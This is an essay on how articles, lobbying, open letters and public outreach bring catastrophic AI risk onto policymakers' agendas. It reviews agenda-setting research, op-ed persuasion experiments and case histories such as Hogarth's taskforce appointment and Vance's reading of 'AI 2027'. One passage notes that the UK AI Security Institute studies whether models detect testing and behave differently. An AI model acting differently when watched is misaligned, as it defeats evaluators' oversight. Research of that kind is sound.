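# Articles, lobbying and public outreach as ways of raising awareness of AI risk among policymakers

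## How an issue reaches the policy agenda

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some people who worry about it expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most or all fields, before anyone knows how to control it. Others are more concerned that people might use AI to make weapons. Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Those who think the risk is serious often want governments to act on it, and someone with limited time and money has to decide whether it is better to write about the risk, lobby lawmakers or mobilise the public.

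Each route gives policymakers something different. An article or a book presents an argument. Direct lobbying means contacting lawmakers, officials or their staff to inform or persuade them, whether for pay or as a volunteer, and it lets them ask questions and push back. An open letter with famous signatories lends authority, since an official who cannot judge the technical claims can still see who endorses them. Outside pressure, which works through voters, the media or protest instead of an organisation's own direct contact, gives policymakers evidence that voters care. An AI accident, which advocates do not control, may win more attention than any article. The surge of attention to AI in the US Congress in 2026 coincided with a run of incidents and insider warnings.

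### Why attention differs from agreement

Political scientists study these routes as agenda-setting. The policy agenda is the set of issues to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time. The decision agenda is the shorter list of issues up for a decision, such as a vote. Far more problems compete for a place than either list can hold. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) attributes this to what Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, meaning that officials lack the time, information and background knowledge to work through every issue, so they choose whom to trust and decide before the evidence is complete. In Washington, most of the issues that people raise on any given day fail for lack of attention, according to *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009).

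Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and it is separate from which side they take. A senator may agree that AI could be catastrophic and still spend the whole year on health care, so an advocate needs to give that senator a reason to spend time on AI. A colleague may think about AI every day and want fewer rules on it. The advocate needs to change that colleague's mind, and an article that only makes AI more salient to them could set the advocate back. A message that achieves one of these goals may do nothing for the other.

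### What the media can do

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw's classic 1972 study of salience, compared what voters cared about with what the news covered. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, and asked each to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that carried nearly all of the town's political news. The correlation between the media's emphasis on issues and the voters' was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. McCombs and Shaw quoted Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly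 successful in telling its readers what to think about".

McCombs and Shaw did not claim to have proved that the media shaped voters' priorities. They compared voters as a group with the media as a group at a single moment, and their tables list only five main issues, so a high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Editors might also have been following their readers. McCombs and Shaw thought this less likely because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill, but voters and editors could both have been reacting to the same war. Ten years later, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, scholars still disagreed about who influenced whom.

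The evidence on officials is less consistent. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, compared 19 studies of whether media coverage changes politicians' priorities. Almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from what the researchers counted as politics. Those who found strong effects had counted talk, such as a president's speeches and press releases, much of which is aimed at the media. Researchers who looked at laws and spending found much weaker effects.

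Walgrave and Van Aelst also suggest that media coverage is more likely to move an issue up the agenda if the issue is new to politicians, if nobody could observe it without the media, if one institution is clearly responsible for it or if the stories point towards a solution. Catastrophic AI risk fits the first two conditions well but the last two badly. Responsibility for AI is spread across many committees and agencies, and an honest article about the risk has to contain a lot of uncertainty and can rarely point to an agreed remedy.

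### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed insiders in the US federal government for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He came away doubting that the media had much independent effect on the government's agenda, because he thought they mostly reported what was already happening in government. His explanation has three parts, which he called streams because each flows largely independently of the others.

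The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as problems for government. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists in universities, agencies, think tanks and interest groups revise for years. Cairney and Zahariadis explain that a proposal survives if it looks workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and is reasonably likely to be accepted by the public and elected officials. The politics stream covers elections, the balance of power between parties, pressure from interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood.

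Major policy change needs a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness to coincide. The short period when they do is called a policy window. Most windows close before anyone has used them, because attention moves on faster than people can write good policy. If an advocate convinces a senator that AI could be catastrophic but has no proposal to offer, the senator may have moved on to another crisis by the time a bill exists. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, officials may also give a problem sustained attention only once they know that a solution is available. Drafting policy can therefore be a way of raising awareness.

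A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that draws officials' attention to a problem and sometimes opens a window for policy change. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews Thomas Birkland's work on why similar events have different effects. According to that work, an event's effect depends on whether the public already cares about the area, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. On this account, an advocate's years of writing and meeting people might influence policy only after an accident.

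Kingdon's framework is easier to apply after the fact than in advance. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 meaningful applications by researchers between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. They note that the framework's flexibility made it popular but also makes it hard to test. An advocate can use the streams to check what is missing, but can't rely on them to predict when a window will open.

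### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated-equilibrium theory to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal. The theory starts from the same shortage of attention. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues say that governments cope by leaving most issues to small communities of specialists, who can work on thousands of topics in parallel and make minor adjustments. Congress and the president can handle only a few issues at a time. When one interest dominates a specialist community, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly, and a simple, widely accepted image of the policy usually protects it. Civilian nuclear power in the United States was protected by an image of economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked nuclear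 power to danger and environmental damage, which gave new people a reason to get involved.

In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) analysed federal policy documents, traditional media and social media from the period when the US government first took up AI. He found plenty of attention to AI's social and ethical side, but judged it partly superficial because concern about innovation and geopolitical competition tended to absorb it. Advocates who want officials to see AI as a possible catastrophe have to displace this focus on innovation and competition or fit their concerns within it.

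The theory also implies that pressure can build for a long time without visible results until a fairly small event sets off a large change. That may be true, but it is also convenient for advocates, because years without visible results could mean either that pressure is building or that their work is useless.

### From hearing of a risk to voting on it

Several steps come between a legislator first hearing of a risk and voting on a bill about it. Someone in the office reads or hears about the risk. The legislator decides it deserves staff time, raises it in a speech or asks for a hearing. Someone drafts a bill and looks for cosponsors (legislators who formally and publicly add their names to it). A committee has to take up the bill, and the leadership has to schedule a vote. These steps produce three different results, and advocates often report one as if it were another.

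| Result | What an observer might see | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A legislator can describe the risk when someone asks | Whether the legislator will spend any time on it |
| Agenda access | A committee holds a hearing, or an office puts a staff member on the issue | Which side officials will take, and whether a vote will follow |
| Position-taking | A legislator makes a public commitment, cosponsors a bill or votes | Whether the bill becomes law and changes anything |

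Public attention to AI shows how a route can work at one step and fail at the next. Signé describes a 2024 study in which Schiff tested whether discussion of AI on social media shaped the agenda in Congress. When the public paid more attention to AI in general, policymakers followed. But the public led them only on AI's economic side, and had no such influence when it discussed the ethics of AI. A campaign about human extinction might therefore help to produce more hearings on AI and find that the hearings are about jobs. (Schiff compared economic with ethical discussion and did not measure talk of catastrophe separately, so this is an extrapolation.)

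The later steps are also harder. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) examined several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that institutional friction, meaning resistance to change from procedures and competing actors, increases further along the policy cycle. The people who matter also change. Signé reviews work that separates getting a proposal onto the agenda from getting it adopted, which depends mainly on vetoes, party numbers and bargaining between coalitions. Skill at writing articles may therefore help little with adoption.

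### Why influence is hard to measure

Advocates would like to know the counterfactual effect of an action, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a single bill, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Press coverage, public concern and government attention tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell what put an issue on the agenda. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about crime and congressional hearings on crime all rose at once in the United States. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and Jones, with James True, conclude in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that nobody can say which of the three trends was the primary cause, because each fed the others.

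Policymakers choose what they read and whom they meet. If legislators who accept a briefing on AI risk later support a bill more often than those who decline, the briefing may have persuaded them, or they may have accepted it because they were already interested. Policymakers can also be advocates themselves. *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that about 40 per cent of the advocates it identified were government officials, so an outside group may claim to have persuaded someone who was already lobbying colleagues for the same thing.

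Advocates mostly describe the meetings that went well, because they need to show donors and supporters that their work matters, and journalists prefer striking cases. Baumgartner, Berry and their co-authors tried to avoid this bias by sampling. They drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years. Little happened on most of them, and defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. Campaigners for new AI laws usually lack this advantage because they want to change existing policy.

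A field experiment deals with selection more directly. Researchers choose at random who receives a message in real conditions, so the two groups should differ only by chance beforehand. Suppose researchers brief 100 of 200 legislators, chosen at random, and later find that 12 of the briefed group and 8 of the others have cosponsored a bill. The organisation that gave the briefings could truthfully report 12 cosponsors among the legislators it met, but the best estimate of its effect is four additional cosponsors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about four fewer to about twelve more. This uncertainty is one reason researchers often measure more frequent but less important outcomes, such as whether an office opens an email. Experiments also have other limits. Briefed legislators may pass the message on to the comparison group, and researchers cannot randomly assign a famous scientist's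 warning or a major accident.

A historian writing a case history can establish the order of events, rule out a letter as the cause of a bill drafted before the letter was sent, and trace an idea from a memo to a committee over several years. The evidence is strongest when it is specific. If a bill repeats unusual wording from an advocate's memo, the memo very probably shaped the text, though the historian still has to guess whether the sponsor would have introduced some bill on the subject anyway.

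## What published articles do to readers and to public discussion

An article about AI risk can affect policy in two ways. A policymaker or a member of their staff may read it and change their mind, or other people may read it and talk about it until officials notice. Researchers have run experiments on both, mostly with articles on other subjects and a few with warnings about AI. The experiments measured what people believed or posted online, usually soon after reading, and did not measure how legislators voted.

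### An experiment with five op-eds

An op-ed is a newspaper opinion article, usually by an outside author. Campaigners put a lot of work into op-eds. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published 944 in 2015. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested whether reading one changes people's views.

The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them a dollar for each survey they completed. They randomly assigned each participant to read one of five op-eds or nothing. All five op-eds had appeared in national publications and took libertarian positions. One argued that the government wastes transport money on new projects, and another that politicians bully scientists who question alarming claims about the climate.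 The others defended Wall Street, proposed a flat income tax and called for vouchers to replace the government's health care system for veterans. Participants who read an op-ed saw it with its original masthead and typesetting, and spent two to four minutes reading. Everyone then answered the same questions on all five subjects, and answered them again after 10 and 30 days.

The researchers had chosen one main question for each subject in advance, with answers on a 7-point scale. Readers ended up between 0.43 and 0.92 points closer to the author's view than people who had read nothing. Their views on the other four subjects hardly differed, so they seem to have responded to the particular argument instead of becoming more libertarian in general. Readers from both parties moved towards the author's view, Republicans by 0.88 points on average and Democrats by 0.58.

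The researchers then repeated the experiment, without the climate op-ed, on 2,181 people they called elites. They put the shift across both samples at about half a point. A simple average of the figures below gives 0.68 for the public and 0.42 for elites.

| Op-ed | Public: shift on 7-point scale | Elites: shift on 7-point scale | Public: rise in agreement (percentage points) | Elites: rise in agreement (percentage points) |
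|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport spending | 0.44 | 0.44 | 15 | 10 |
| Climate | 0.43 | not tested | 11 | not tested |
| Flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 | 20 | 2 |
| Veterans' health care | 0.77 | 0.05 | 28 | 8 |
| Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 | 28 | 26 |
| Average reported | about 0.5 across both samples | | 20 | 12 |

The results for elites are less consistent than the averages suggest. The flat-tax op-ed had a clear effect on elites' answers to the main question but not on a combined measure of several questions on the subject, while the veterans op-ed had a clear effect only on the combined measure. Only the op-eds on transport and Wall Street had clear effects on both. Without the Wall Street op-ed, the average rise in agreement among elites would be about 7 points instead of 12.

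The reported rates of agreement also depend on how the researchers defined it. In *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), a news article about the research, Coppock said that 65 to 70 per cent of readers agreed with the author, compared with 50 per cent of the control group. The researchers gave each person a combined score on the subject and counted them as agreeing if it was above the midpoint of the public control group, so half of that group agreed by definition. A reader counted as persuaded may have moved from just below the midpoint to just above it and still have opposed the author's policy. Coppock and colleagues acknowledged that they had not planned this measure in advance, and they tried other cut-offs. A looser one gave a rise of 13 points for the public and 6 for elites, and a stricter one gave 21 and 11.

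After ten days the effects had shrunk by about half. Among the public, they then barely changed up to day 30. The researchers tentatively suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to the front of a reader's mind, which wears off, and also gives the reader information, which lasts longer. Elites had only one follow-up survey, after ten days, so the evidence for a month-long effect comes entirely from the public sample.

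A later list of corrections, *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, fixes seven sentences in the article that disagreed with its own tables or data. Two of those sentences gave the sample sizes as 3,567 and 2,169, figures that the news coverage repeated. None of the corrections changes a conclusion. One concerns the article's claim that elites spent less time reading than the public did. On the veterans op-ed, elites spent about 31 seconds more, perhaps because they were looking for faults, and the op-ed barely changed their answers to the main question.

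### Cost per mind changed

Coppock and colleagues also estimated what it costs to change one reader's mind with an op-ed:

cost per mind changed = cost of the op-ed ÷ (number of readers × share of readers whose minds change)

They made informal inquiries about the cost and found that the going rate for ghost-writing and placing an op-ed was $5,000 to $25,000. As a higher figure, they used the price of a similarly sized advertisement in the weekday opinion section of the *New York Times*, about $50,000.

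The researchers' estimate of the number of readers involved more guesswork. They multiplied a publication's circulation by the share of its readers who look at the opinion section, and assumed that a quarter of those people read any given op-ed. For the *New York Times* this gives 2,134,150 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 507,000 readers. The 95 per cent came from the newspaper's internal survey. No such survey was available for *USA Today* or *Newsweek*, so the researchers assumed 50 per cent. The average across the four publications was about 408,000, which they rounded to 400,000.

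In their most favourable case, an op-ed costs $5,000, reaches 400,000 people and changes the minds of 20 per cent of them, or 80,000 people at about 6 cents each. In a more cautious case, it costs $50,000, reaches 200,000 people and changes the minds of 10 per cent, or 20,000 people at $2.50 each. They concluded that any estimate between 50 cents and $3 per person persuaded was reasonable.

The least certain assumption is that a quarter of opinion readers read each op-ed. If the true share were a tenth of that, the cost in the cautious case would rise from $2.50 to $25. The calculation also leaves out op-eds that no newspaper accepts. The 20 per cent is the effect immediately after reading, so an advocate who cares about opinion a month later should use something closer to the 10 per cent.

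Even a successful op-ed changes national opinion very little. Coppock and colleagues estimate that about 0.2 per cent of American adults read it. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, opinion across the country moves by 0.02 percentage points.

Hundreds of thousands of an op-ed's readers have no say over AI policy, so an advocate pays far more per policymaker persuaded than per reader persuaded. Suppose an op-ed costs $25,000 and 200 congressional staff read it (an invented number, since nobody has published a count). If it has the average effect that Coppock and colleagues found among elites, 12 percentage points, it changes the minds of 24 staff at about $1,000 each. If half of the effect has faded after ten days, the cost is about $2,000 each. That might still be good value, but it is several hundred times the published estimate.

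### How far this applies to policymakers

The researchers drew the elites in the experiment from a list of 32,498 email addresses of people they considered political or policy professionals. The list included congressional staff, state legislators, journalists, television producers, law professors, think-tank scholars, trade-association staff, bankers and traders. About 7 per cent of them took part, without payment. Others replied that they were too busy or did not take political surveys, and many journalists said that their employers forbade it. The main results pool everyone who answered, so they don't show whether congressional staff changed their views as much as law professors did.

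The participants were also shown the article, whereas people ordinarily skip op-eds that look boring or that they expect to disagree with. Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may be an upper bound for this reason. They describe two less encouraging field experiments with newspapers. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan sent randomly chosen households in Virginia the *Washington Post*, the *Washington Times* or neither. They found little sign that this changed political knowledge or opinions about political events, although both newspapers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford tested newspaper stories and found large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory, but in the field only one of 17 outcomes, an attitude, shifted significantly. Many of the people in these field experiments may never have read the newspapers, which makes the experiments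 poor tests of what reading does. But anyone who publishes an article also faces the problem that many people may not read it.

Two of the three researchers, Ekins and Kirby, worked at the Cato Institute, whose scholars had written most of the op-eds. Cato paid for the participants' rewards and agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found. Since chance decided who read what and the main questions were fixed beforehand, this connection gives little reason to doubt the basic result. It is harder to know whether the result extends to a subject like AI. People already have opinions about taxes and bankers, and a flat tax is a definite proposal that a reader can accept or reject. The climate op-ed came closest to the debate over AI risk, because it was partly about how seriously to take a danger. It had the smallest effect of the five on the combined measure, at 0.28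 standard deviations, while the others ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7. (It argued that people were too alarmed, and climate change was already a partisan subject, so one shouldn't read much into this.)

The more serious limitation is that Coppock and colleagues measured opinions, not behaviour. The elites answered anonymously, and a staff member could move half a point towards the author's position without ever mentioning the subject to the legislator they work for. The surveys also provide little evidence about salience, because they did not ask participants how much the subject mattered to them compared with other subjects. The study is evidence that an op-ed can move someone's private position, but not that it can get the subject onto the agenda or change a legislator's vote, which also matter to an advocate.

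### From articles to public discussion

An article may have more effect by starting public discussion than by persuading its readers. This is hard to measure because editors publish what people are already interested in. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to randomize when some of their articles appeared.

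The researchers worked with 48 outlets, most of them small, and used 33 in the main experiments. For each experiment, they picked a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed to write about one specific subject within it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, randomly picked one for the outlets to publish in, and used the other for comparison. They compared weeks instead of readers because anyone in the country might see or hear about an article, so they couldn't keep a comparison group unaffected. Between October 2014 and March 2016, they ran 35 of these experiments across 11 policy areas.

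On the first day after publication, the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4 per cent, or about 4,400 posts. The effect had gone by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles produced about 13,000 additional posts, which equals 62.7 per cent of an average day's volume, or an increase of about 10 per cent for the whole week. About 3,300 more people than usual posted on the first day, so the rise did not come only from the same people posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved by 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles.

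This is a striking result for about three small outlets, but AI was not one of the 11 policy areas. The researchers' search for pairs of similar weeks also tended to lead them to quiet periods, and the random timing ruled out stories based on breaking news. An article about AI risk published in the autumn of 2026 would compete with a lot of other AI news. The experiment also cannot show that placing several articles at once works better than placing one, because it compared a group of articles only with no additional articles. The size of the outlet may matter more than coordination. In an informal check without random assignment, King, Schneer and White looked at a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, published when little else was happening in that area. Discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 per cent for a day.

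King, Schneer and White did not measure whether any official noticed. If the pattern Walgrave and Van Aelst found holds for AI, a burst of articles is more likely to lead to a speech than to a law. Their review also suggests that an author should name the committee that could act and the bill it could take up, because coverage seems to have more influence when responsibility and a solution are clear. This advice comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, and would be more convincing if someone had tested two versions of the same article.

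A week of online discussion is also short compared with the time it takes to organise a hearing. If officials respond more to sustained attention than to a brief rise, one round of articles will do little unless something keeps people discussing the subject after the first week.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Some critics object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style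 of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a 10-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

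The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause present harms. In the second, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. The critics would have predicted this fall, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the third experiment found no such fall. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

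The critics' objection may still hold, because an experiment on individual readers can't show how policymakers divide their time. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a congressional committee with time for two hearings on AI has to choose, and warnings about extinction could crowd out present harms there even if they never do so in readers' minds. The experiment doesn't settle the matter for advocates who take the result as good news either, because people became more worried about catastrophe but still ranked it below other problems with AI. A politician who follows voters' priorities would probably start with those.

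Headlines also give a weak version of the case for worrying about AI, since they leave out most of the argument. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience that heard much more of it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

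Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

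This is weak evidence. There was no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll, and nobody asked them again a month later. They had also chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, and their median answer was already around 50 per cent before it began. When AI researchers answered a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the clause about companies carrying on unimpeded, their median answer was 5 per cent. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority could hardly rise, because 93 per cent of the audience already held that view. Still, if the pattern by familiarity is real, it would help to explain why an argument might persuade a policymaker new to the subject but not their technical adviser.

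Neither study compares a long article with a talk, a video or a set of headlines for the same audience, so advocates have little evidence for choosing between formats. The two studies used different questions and scales and very different people, so ranking the formats by the size of the changes would be a mistake.

### Argument, source and exposure

An article's effect depends on its arguments, its source (who wrote it and where it appeared) and its exposure (whether anyone reads it). People who write about AI risk tend to assume that better arguments persuade more policymakers. These three factors can be tested separately, at least in part.

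Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, tested whether the source of a news item affects readers. They worked with Focus Online, a very large German news website, and recruited about 15,000 of its readers across four experiments. Participants browsed a copy of the homepage that the researchers controlled. It carried a short true or false news item, placed either among the site's own stories or in an advertising slot under the name of an outlet the researchers invented. The researchers told participants the truth at the end.

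In the experiment on crime, 68.5 per cent of people who saw a true item among the site's own stories knew that crime in Germany had fallen, compared with 35.2 per cent of those who saw a false item there, a difference of 33 percentage points. When the same items appeared under the invented outlet's name, the difference was still 24 points. The reputation of a major news site therefore added about 9 points, less than one might expect. The other three experiments gave similar results.

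But which news item people saw had almost no effect on how safe they felt walking at night or whether they wanted facial recognition in public places. The other experiments also found almost no effect on attitudes or policy preferences. An official could learn from a news item that a well-known scientist fears human extinction and be no more inclined to regulate AI.

Comparing the German experiment with the op-ed experiment can't isolate the effect of argument, because too much else varied. The op-eds argued for a policy and changed people's views on it, while the German items only reported facts. But the op-eds were also much longer and addressed the questions the researchers later asked, whereas the German items didn't mention facial recognition. The experiments also took place in different countries with different readers.

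The op-ed experiment can't isolate the effect of argument quality either. The Wall Street op-ed had about twice as much effect on the public as the climate op-ed, but the two differed in subject, author and outlet. Coppock and colleagues used real, unmodified articles to make the test realistic, and they say this prevents them from identifying which feature changed people's minds. To find out whether quality matters, researchers would need to give similar readers a strong and a weak argument for the same conclusion, under the same author's name and in the same outlet. None of the experiments described here did this, for AI risk or any other subject. Quality probably makes some difference, especially to officials who can ask their own experts, but how much has not been measured.

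There is better evidence that coverage changes the opinions of people who see it. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* describes experiments in which coverage from unfamiliar local and foreign outlets, once seen, changed people's opinions about as much as coverage from established ones. The unknown outlets were limited mainly because people avoided them. This is mildly encouraging for someone with a good article on AI risk and no contact at a national newspaper. A small publication may do almost as well, provided the author also finds a way to get the right people to read the article.

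## Essays, books and open letters on AI risk that reached governments

None of the experiments with articles tracked whether a text reached government officials. The only evidence on this comes from case histories, including several about AI risk since 2023. In some, an official publicly replied to the text or said they had read it. In others, an official did something that resembled what the author wanted, which is much weaker evidence that the text reached government.

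### Ian Hogarth and the UK's AI taskforce

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, wrote an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race between companies to build what he called "God-like" AI, which he warned could in the worst case destroy humanity. Two months later the UK government made him head of its new £100 million AI taskforce. The essay may have contributed to his appointment. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models for dangers and now has about 100 staff.

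The order of events makes that unlikely. The UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the taskforce in the same month as the essay, and ministers can hardly have found the money in a few days. They presented the taskforce largely as a way to build British capability in foundation models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The post of chair was also vacant before Hogarth filled it. Business Connect reported at the time that the government would name a chair in the summer and that Matt Clifford, who chaired its research agency ARIA, would advise the prime minister in the meantime.

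The essay may still have helped him to get the job. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) calls it viral and mentions the appointment straight afterwards, but does not claim that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had read it. Hogarth also had other qualifications, having invested in more than 50 AI companies and spent six years co-writing an annual report on the state of AI. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, introduced him as a renowned investor and AI specialist. He might have been on the shortlist without the essay, and nobody outside government knows who else was on it.

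Private contacts are another possible explanation for what the government did. According to TIME, Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies and helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. Clarke (2025), in *Matt Clifford*, calls him the prime minister's "unofficial machine learning tsar". An adviser like this can raise a worry about AI in conversation, which leaves historians much less evidence than a newspaper essay does.

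The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute instead to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the taskforce was already a month old when they met. At the meeting, Sunak secured a promise of access to the companies' models before release. Without that access the taskforce would have had much less to test, so the meeting probably did more than the essay to shape the institute.

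Hogarth's priorities in office also differed from those in his essay. He told TIME that the taskforce would start with near-term risks, such as AI tools that help people carry out cyberattacks or design dangerous pathogens. That was probably sensible, since officials could test for those dangers straight away. The institute has since studied whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which is closer to the essay's subject. Advocates who count his appointment as a victory for the argument about superintelligence should allow for this difference in priorities.

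### Yudkowsky's article and the White House

On 29 March 2023 *TIME* magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been writing about AI risk for about two decades. He wanted governments to shut down all large AI training runs indefinitely, and to be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the ban. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

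The next day Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, read that phrase to Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, and asked whether the president was as worried. She laughed (Asher, 2023), then said that the government already had a process for dealing with the risks of AI (The White House, 2023).

This article is clearly linked to the briefing, because Doocy, a reporter, repeated its unusual wording within a day of publication. But the exchange doesn't show that any policymaker had read the article, and Jean-Pierre's answer committed the government to nothing. President Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight seven months later. By then he and his staff had met the heads of the leading companies and Congress had held several hearings, so Yudkowsky probably deserves little of the credit.

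### Two forecasts and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays totaling about 165 pages, in June 2024. He was in his early twenties and had recently lost his job as a safety researcher at OpenAI. He wrote that AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027, warned that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people, and expected the US government to take over the work in something like the Manhattan Project. He also wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from China.

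Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's essays on social media in September 2024. She held no office, but her father won the presidency six weeks later. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI before China. The commissioners may have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner, but people had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for years, and the commission's job of monitoring China gave it other reasons to recommend a race.

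If the essays did influence the commission, many people worried about AI would regret that influence. A reader can accept the forecast that AI will soon be extremely powerful, ignore the warning about control, and conclude that their own country should build it first.

There is better evidence that a policymaker read "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and four co-authors. It describes month by month how companies automate AI research and, in one of its two endings, the resulting AI kills everyone. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), published on 15 May. A few days later, Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome. In that interview, published on 21 May as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*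 (Douthat, 2025), Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest and was worried.

Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might carry on during an American pause. Some people who worry about AI saw this as a failure, since Vance's first thought was still the race with China. Others were pleased that a vice president had treated a pause as a real possibility. Both readings fit what he said. Vance had worked in venture capital and was already interested in technology, so he might have given the same answer without seeing the scenario.

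Vance's remark is good evidence of awareness, but it is no evidence of agenda access, because he didn't propose anything and the administration went on opposing regulation. He has expressed unease about AI since then, but it sounds more like religious discomfort than like anything in Kokotajlo's scenario. In September 2026 he told a Christian podcaster that there was "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

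### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book in September 2025, two and a half years after the *TIME* article. It makes the same case at greater length and asks governments to agree to an international ban on building superintelligence. It became a bestseller, and several former officials endorsed it, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said in his endorsement that he was still sceptical about extinction but this might be a failure of his imagination.

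Endorsements like these show that people with government experience took the book seriously, although publishers ask for endorsements from people they think will say yes. Former officials are also freer than serving ones to take up a strange-sounding cause.

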